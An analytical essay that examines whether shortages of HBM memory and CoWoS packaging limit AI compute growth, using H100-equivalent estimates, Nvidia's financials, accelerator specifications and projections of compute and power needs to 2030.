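The computing power that the AI industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, although packaging or memory has been in short supply the whole time. The shortages limit how many accelerators companies can build. Total compute also depends on the performance of each accelerator, which is rising faster from Blackwell to Rubin than the supply of parts.

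### The case for a cap

The argument that memory and packaging cap AI compute has three premises: every accelerator needs both, the supply of both can grow only so fast, and nothing can replace them quickly. If all three hold, the argument goes, compute can grow no faster than the supply of whichever is scarcer.

Nearly all AI accelerators need HBM. A few companies sell processors for generating text that don't use it, but these make up a small part of the market.

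The premise about supply holds better over one year than over several. TSMC expanded CoWoS capacity almost fivefold in the two years to the end of 2025, far more than most people expected. The analysis firm Creative Strategies first estimated 2025 capacity at 25,000–30,000 wafers a month and later raised the figure to more than 80,000, according to its *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough*. Memory supply has less room to exceed expectations. According to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*, data centres will use roughly 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. If they outbid every other buyer for the remaining 30%, their supply would grow by about 43%, and any further growth would have to come from new fabs and denser DRAM.

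Nvidia can't replace a missing memory stack with another part, but AI companies can change their models and software so that the same work needs less memory.

Even if all three premises were exactly true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. The premises limit the number of accelerators, but total compute also depends on how much each accelerator can do with its share of memory and packaging, which they don't limit.

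### Units times performance

Analysts add up different accelerators by converting them into H100 equivalents (H100e). They divide an accelerator's speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100, about 2 quadrillion operations per second. A B300 counts as about 2.25 H100e and a Rubin as about 8.75. Growth then splits into two factors:

growth in compute = growth in units × growth in performance per unit

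| What was growing | Units | Performance per unit | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and Google accelerators, Q3 2023 to Q3 2024 | 2.46× | 1.05× | 2.58× |
| Leading AI supercomputers, per year | 1.6× | 1.6× | 2.5× |
| Google's TPUs, Q2 to Q3 2026 | 1.65× | 1.2× | 2× |

The top row adds up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. Nvidia and Google produced about 660,000 accelerators in the third quarter of 2023 and 1.62 million in the same quarter of 2024. Performance per unit hardly changed, because Nvidia was mostly selling more H100s and had begun selling the much weaker H20 in China. Nearly all the growth in compute therefore had to come from more packages, at a time when packaging was the bottleneck. For the largest computers, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that growth came equally from more chips and better performance per chip. The TPU figures come from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*,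 which attributes the difference between growth in units and growth in compute to a shift towards more powerful chips.

If memory is the bottleneck, compute grows with the supply of HBM multiplied by the compute that each terabyte supports.

| Accelerator | H100e | HBM | H100e per TB of HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 80 GB | 12.5 |
| H200 | 1 | 141 GB | 7.1 |
| B300 | 2.25 | 288 GB | 7.8 |
| Rubin | 8.75 | 288 GB | 30.4 |

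Suppose memory makers ship enough HBM one year for 1,000 B300s, and 55% more the next. If Nvidia keeps making B300s, it can build 1,550 and compute grows by 55%. If it switches to Rubin, it can still build 1,550, but compute grows sixfold. Packaging capacity would also allow about as many Rubins as B300s, since their packages are about the same size.

The sixfold figure overstates Rubin's improvement, because its extra arithmetic speed is mostly in small number formats. A Rubin is only about 1.8 times as fast as a B300 on 16-bit numbers and has 2.4 times the memory bandwidth. The same switch would therefore raise 16-bit compute 2.8-fold and total bandwidth 3.7-fold. Epoch AI cautions that H100e ignores differences in memory and is most accurate for training. Bandwidth is the better measure for generating text.

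### When each accelerator takes more memory

When HBM limits production, compute grows more slowly than memory supply if new accelerators increase memory by more than compute. Between the H100 and the B300, Nvidia raised memory per accelerator 3.6-fold and 8-bit compute only 2.25-fold. If HBM supply had doubled during the switch from one to the other, Nvidia could have built 556 B300s for every 1,000 H100s it had built before. Total compute would have risen by just 25% and total bandwidth by a third, while the number of accelerators fell by almost half. The B300s would still have been worth building, because they can hold larger models and longer conversations.

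Rubin Ultra could have repeated this on a larger scale. Patel and colleagues expected it to carry 1 TB of HBM and to be a main reason Nvidia would still take the largest share of HBM in 2027. With 55% more memory than 1,000 Rubins need, Nvidia could build only 436 accelerators with 1 TB each. Each would have to do 3.6 times the work of a Rubin to match the output of Rubins built with the same memory. An accelerator with that much memory is hard to justify while HBM is scarce, unless customers need memory capacity more than computing power.

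### Growth during the shortage

In late October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that new computing capacity was doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown about sixfold, even though TSMC could meet only about 80% of its customers' need for CoWoS. Supply can grow very fast and still fall short if demand grows faster.

Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. Its data ended in July, before Nvidia had recorded any Rubin sales, so any slowdown might only be a lull before a new generation of chips.

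The total in use has grown quickly too. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a stock of more than 15 million H100e in January 2026. Epoch AI put it at 20.2 million on 31 March, according to *Largest AI Data Center*. The rise fits the sales figures. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's sales at 2.96 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5% of the total, which implies about 4.5 million for all the companies it covers.

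New compute grew 2.7-fold in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The four big designers' spending grew 2.6-fold on HBM and 2.1-fold on packaging. By this rough comparison, compute per dollar of packaging rose by nearly 30%, while compute per dollar of HBM barely changed, as the table above would predict for a year in which Nvidia moved to the B300. The supply of memory therefore set the pace of compute growth quite closely in 2025. This may not hold for 2026 and 2027, when Rubin replaces Blackwell.

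Useful output can grow faster than compute. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Faster memory, better links between accelerators and better software could all contribute. The amount of work AI systems do could therefore keep growing even if H100e were capped.

### How much of Nvidia's growth is volume

Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose by 110% in the year to October 2026, to $107.6 billion. Revenue is a poor measure of how many accelerators a company makes, because it also rises when the company raises its prices or switches to more expensive products.

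Gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, helps to show how much of NVIDIA's revenue growth came from a higher markup. The company-wide margin was 74.8%, up from 73.4% a year earlier. NVIDIA therefore took in $3.97 for every dollar of production cost, less than 6% more than the previous $3.76. Production costs rose by about 92%, from $15.2 billion to $29.2 billion. So nearly all of the growth came from making more products, or products that cost more to make, rather than from a higher markup.

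Cost growth overstates the growth in volume, because memory other than HBM became far more expensive during the year and a newer accelerator costs more than an older one. CoWoS capacity had grown by about 55% when these accelerators were packaged, which gives a rough lower figure. The number of accelerators probably grew by between 55% and 90%, though outside packaging firms and errors in the capacity estimates make that range uncertain. Compute may have grown faster than revenue, since Nvidia is unlikely to charge 3.9 times as much for a Rubin as for a B300.

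Rising prices will make spending a much worse measure of HBM supply in 2027. TrendForce expects the average HBM price to rise by 122% that year and shipments, measured in bits, to grow by 50–60%. Together, these increases would raise HBM spending to 3.3–3.6 times its 2026 level.

### Growth without the shortage

AI compute grew 2.5-fold a year during the shortages, and nobody has observed how fast it would have grown without them. High use of HBM and CoWoS shows that more supply would have helped, but not how much more compute the industry would have built.

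By rough estimates for the third quarter of 2026, memory and packaging were each enough for about 4 to 5 million Rubins, and the logic available to AI companies was enough for about 7.1 million. With unlimited memory and packaging, output could have been roughly 40–80% higher before logic became the limit. An industry growing 2.5-fold a year makes up that difference in four to eight months. On these numbers, the shortage delays compute by some months but does not by itself lower the long-run growth rate. The delay would lengthen if memory and packaging kept growing more slowly than logic.

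Even that may overstate the loss. Operators might have lacked the electricity to run the extra accelerators, and buyers would also have needed the money to pay for them. Networking chips and general-purpose processors would have used some of the logic capacity. Scarcity has also raised supply, because memory makers might not have expanded so quickly without high prices and customer deposits.

There is better evidence that some demand is going unmet. SK Hynix says customers want more than twice as much HBM as it can supply, though customers may inflate their requests. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla found in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate them. Their finding is independent of what a memory maker tells its investors. But part of the demand for tokens exists only at today's prices, so we can't infer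 from it how many accelerators companies would buy.

### How designers and AI companies adapt

The most direct response is to put less memory in each accelerator. Until mid-2026, Nvidia planned Rubin Ultra with 12-high stacks of HBM4E. Since then it has also considered 8-high HBM4E and HBM4 in either height, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026). Liu and Liu, in *Nvidia Weighs Radical Idea*, also reported that Nvidia might use less HBM than planned because of the shortage. Nvidia had still not settled the specification in August, and several cloud companies were considering similar memory cuts in their own accelerators.

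An 8-high stack has a third less capacity than a 12-high one but the same bandwidth, because both have the same number of data wires. The speed of each wire depends on the memory's generation. TrendForce expects 14–16 gigabits per second per wire from HBM4E and 11–12 from improved HBM4. With 2,048 wires, that is 3.6–4.1 TB/s per stack for HBM4E and 2.8–3.1 TB/s for HBM4, so falling back to HBM4 would reduce bandwidth by about a quarter. TrendForce says Nvidia's main aim for Rubin Ultra is speed, with a larger number of accelerators second. If so, Nvidia will use fewer layers before it gives up HBM4E, unless the memory makers can't get HBM4E approved in time.

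Using 8-high stacks instead of 12-high ones lets the same number of DRAM dies supply 50% more accelerators. How much room for conversations this loses overall depends on how operators run their models. If every accelerator holds its own copy of the 70 GB model used earlier, each has room for 22 long conversations instead of 40, so three accelerators with 8-high stacks hold 66 conversations, compared with 80 on two with 12-high stacks. If operators spread a trillion-parameter model over a 72-accelerator rack, they lose very little. A rack with 12-high stacks has 19.7 TB left for conversations. The same number of dies in 8-high stacks supplies one and a half racks, which have 19.2 TB left and 50% more arithmetic throughput and bandwidth.

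Packaging limits this gain because each extra accelerator needs space on a CoWoS wafer. In the third quarter of 2026, packaging capacity would have limited the increase to about 10% at most, and possibly to zero. Shorter stacks will help a lot only if TSMC expands packaging faster than memory makers expand HBM production.

Software changes can reduce memory use. The next table shows how two such changes affect the earlier example of a B300 running a 70-billion-parameter model with conversations of 32,768 tokens, assuming that memory bandwidth sets the speed.

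| Change | Conversations that fit | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| None (one byte per number) | 40 | 1,120 |
| Parameters at half a byte | 47 | 1,310 |
| KV cache at half the size | 81 | 2,250 |
| Both | 94 | 2,620 |

Storing the parameters in fewer bits raises output by only 17% here, compared with a doubling for a single user, because the cached conversations take up most of the memory. Halving the size of the cache doubles output, which is as good as adding a second accelerator for this kind of work. A smaller cache does little for short conversations or conventional training.

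These gains arrive slowly, and some have already been made. Epoch AI found that earlier number formats took three to four years to come into wide use. Very low precision can make a model less accurate, and developers of recent models have already made the easiest cuts to cache size. Developers also tend to use freed memory for longer contexts, which raises memory demand again.

Moving idle conversations to cheaper memory also helps. If half of the open conversations are waiting for the user at any moment, an operator could keep about twice as many open with the same HBM, though without generating more tokens per second. But the cheaper memory is scarce too. In June, TrendForce (2026) estimated that Nvidia would get only about 60% of the low-power DRAM it needed for 2027. Nvidia responded by halving the amount in each Vera Rubin module. With half the memory per module, that 60% is enough for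 about 120% of the planned modules. Nvidia can therefore build all the modules it planned, and its customers are left with the smaller problem of having less room for idle caches.

### Who gets the scarce parts

Memory makers and TSMC allocate much of their output months or years ahead, so a buyer who committed early can get parts that a later buyer can't get at any reasonable price. Nvidia benefits most, because its enormous purchase commitments give suppliers a reason to build capacity, and they usually design and test new products for it. Smaller chip designers have less to offer suppliers. According to Cantor, AMD will pay 25% more than Nvidia for the same generation of memory in 2027.

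Patel and colleagues write that Amazon has partly avoided this by buying HBM itself instead of through the partners that help design its accelerators, which lowers its cost. Shipments of Google's TPUs through Broadcom reached about 800,000 units and 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. Google evidently secured the packaging and memory for a very large increase, although its allocation the year before was much smaller than Nvidia's.

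Nvidia's share of packaging may fall further. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reported that Morgan Stanley expected AMD to gain share in 2027 because AI agents need more general-purpose processors. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* gives forecasts of 1.2 million CoWoS wafers for Nvidia, up 57%, and 270,000 for AMD's Venice server processors, up from 50,000. Those 270,000 wafers could otherwise carry about 4.2 million accelerators of Rubin's size. Server processors are thus starting to compete seriously with accelerators for packaging, as they already do for 3 nm logic.

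AI companies are now securing supply themselves. OpenAI reportedly made agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, which CSIS puts at about 40% of world output. Its suppliers can't have meant to turn all of that into HBM soon, because a wafer holds enough DRAM dies for about 4.5 Rubins. At that rate, 900,000 wafers would supply about 4 million accelerators a month before losses, around three times what the whole industry could build in late 2026. OpenAI will probably buy well under the maximum, and much of the memory would be ordinary DRAM for servers.

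Anthropic has reserved roughly 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity starting in 2027, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* describes a larger plan in which Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone would enable more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. They closed the first $35 billion of financing in June, to provide one gigawatt for Anthropic. Buyers with that kind of backing can commit to taking parts years ahead, so a start-up that can't do the same and wants a few thousand accelerators next spring will have to rent them from a company that did.

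Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated during the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Scarcity may be one cause, but these companies also had the most money and data-centre space.

The leading AI companies' compute has grown faster than the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's compute grew 4.4-fold, from 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later, while the world's stock tripled. Epoch AI also finds that the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months, compared with every nine months for the industry. The shortages have therefore held back the biggest developers less than the industry figures suggest.

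But a company can outgrow the industry only by taking a larger share of the world's compute. OpenAI had about 11% at the end of 2025. If its compute kept growing fourfold a year while the world's stock grew 2.5-fold, OpenAI would need the entire stock in less than five years. Well before then, its growth would have to slow to the industry's rate, and memory and packaging would limit it directly.

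### What earlier forecasts assumed

Two well-known forecasts built these limits into their estimates. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (Epoch AI, 2024) estimated how large a training run could become by the end of the decade. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimated the compute behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress.

| | Epoch AI, 2024 | Dean, April 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
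| CoWoS growth per year | 60% planned by TSMC; range 30–100% | 100%, or 65% after allowing for harder manufacturing | About 90% in 2025; 40–90% in 2026 |
| HBM growth per year | 45–60% | 100%, or 65% after the same allowance | Market value up about 90% in 2025; bits up 50–60% in 2027 (forecast) |
| Advanced logic | Unlikely to be the main limit | Very unlikely to be the limit for three years | 3 nm wafers short in 2026 |

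The outcome for packaging fell within Epoch AI's wide range, but TSMC beat the plan that Epoch AI relied on. Planned growth of 60% a year would have raised output from 34,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 54,000 at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 65,000–75,000. Dean correctly expected TSMC to beat its plan, though his allowance for harder manufacturing was slightly too large for 2025.

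Both underestimated how much logic capacity would limit production. Dean expected accelerators to use no more than about 40% of TSMC's combined 5 nm and 3 nm capacity by 2027. That may still prove correct for the two nodes together, since Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used only 10–12% in 2025. But Dean did not anticipate that demand would move to 3 nm, where AI may take 86% of the wafers in 2027.

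Dean forecast a world stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI counted somewhat over 15 million. His estimate of the past was too high, but he expected production to grow 2.2-fold in 2025 and it grew 2.7-fold, so the two errors partly cancelled out. He also expected Rubin to reach 6 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second. It reaches about 4 quadrillion, but its 8-bit speed is higher than his figure implies, so the newest accelerators exceed his forecast when measured in H100e.

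Dean forecast a stock of 40 million H100e at the end of 2026. If quarterly additions have followed the 2.5-fold trend since the last quarter of 2025, the stock will be about 48 million by then.

Epoch AI's main result was a median estimate that a single developer could devote 100 million H100e to training by 2030, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. It assumed that the developer would hold 10–40% of the world's compute and use about 80% of that share for training. At a 25% share, the median estimate requires a world stock of 500 million H100e.

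### From 2027 to 2030

TrendForce forecasts 50–60% more HBM in 2027, and the switch to Rubin will also affect how much compute is added. Suppose Rubins used a quarter of the HBM in 2026 and will use three-quarters in 2027, with B300s using the rest. With 55% more HBM, the compute added in a year would grow 2.9-fold in 8-bit terms and 2.1-fold in 16-bit terms, and total memory bandwidth would grow 2.4-fold. These figures are rough because the real mix includes TPUs and other accelerators, but they suggest that the 2.5-fold trend can continue through another year of scarce memory.

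The switch to Rubin can raise growth only once. After that, further gains in compute per gigabyte have to come from new designs. The following three paths all start from 48 million H100e at the end of 2026. In the slow path, yearly additions grow with HBM supply alone, at 55% a year. The middle path also includes the 1.35-fold yearly improvement in chip efficiency that Dean took from Epoch AI's historical data. The fast path continues the present trend. None of the paths subtracts retired accelerators.

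| End of year | Slow (1.55× a year) | Middle (2.1×) | Fast (2.5×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 100 million | 120 million | 130 million |
| 2028 | 180 million | 260 million | 340 million |
| 2029 | 300 million | 570 million | 850 million |
| 2030 | 490 million | 1.2 billion | 2.1 billion |

Even the slow path almost reaches the 500 million that Epoch AI's 2024 median requires. The paths differ more than fourfold by 2030, although they all assume the same growth in HBM. Compute forecasts that track only memory or packaging therefore leave out most of the uncertainty.

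Growth in HBM could also differ from 55%, because TrendForce's forecast covers only 2027 and several large memory fabs open around 2028. Packaging forecasts are in a similar range: I-Connect007's *Advanced Packaging Key to AI Chip Performance as Moore’s Law Slows* quotes an analyst who expects advanced packaging for AI data-centre chips to grow by 45.5% a year from 2024 to 2030. Forecasts in dollars have become outdated quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor industry enters giga cycle as AI infrastructure spending reshapes demand* reported one in which HBM revenue would pass $100 billion by 2030. With revenue at about $20 billion a quarter in late 2026, the expected price increase alone would take the annual total past $100 billion in 2027.

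Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that present trends can continue to the end of the decade, but names shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons they might not. Another Epoch AI piece, *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, argues that growth will slow because companies could once expand by renting some GPUs, but now need new data centres and fabs. Each round of investment therefore takes longer, and investors want to see results from one round before they pay for the next. Memory production fits this argument well, since a fab ordered in late 2026 would add little supply before 2029.

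The fast path is hard to believe by 2030 because it would need so much electricity. Dean estimated that data centres would need about 550 watts per H100e in 2027. If GPUs keep becoming 1.28 times more efficient each year, as they have historically, that will fall to about 260 watts in 2030. The fast path would then need about 550 gigawatts, more than the 477 gigawatts that the United States generated on average in 2023. The middle path would need about 310 gigawatts and the slow one about 130. Even if memory makers and TSMC keep up with the present trend, a shortage of power will probably end it before the decade is over.
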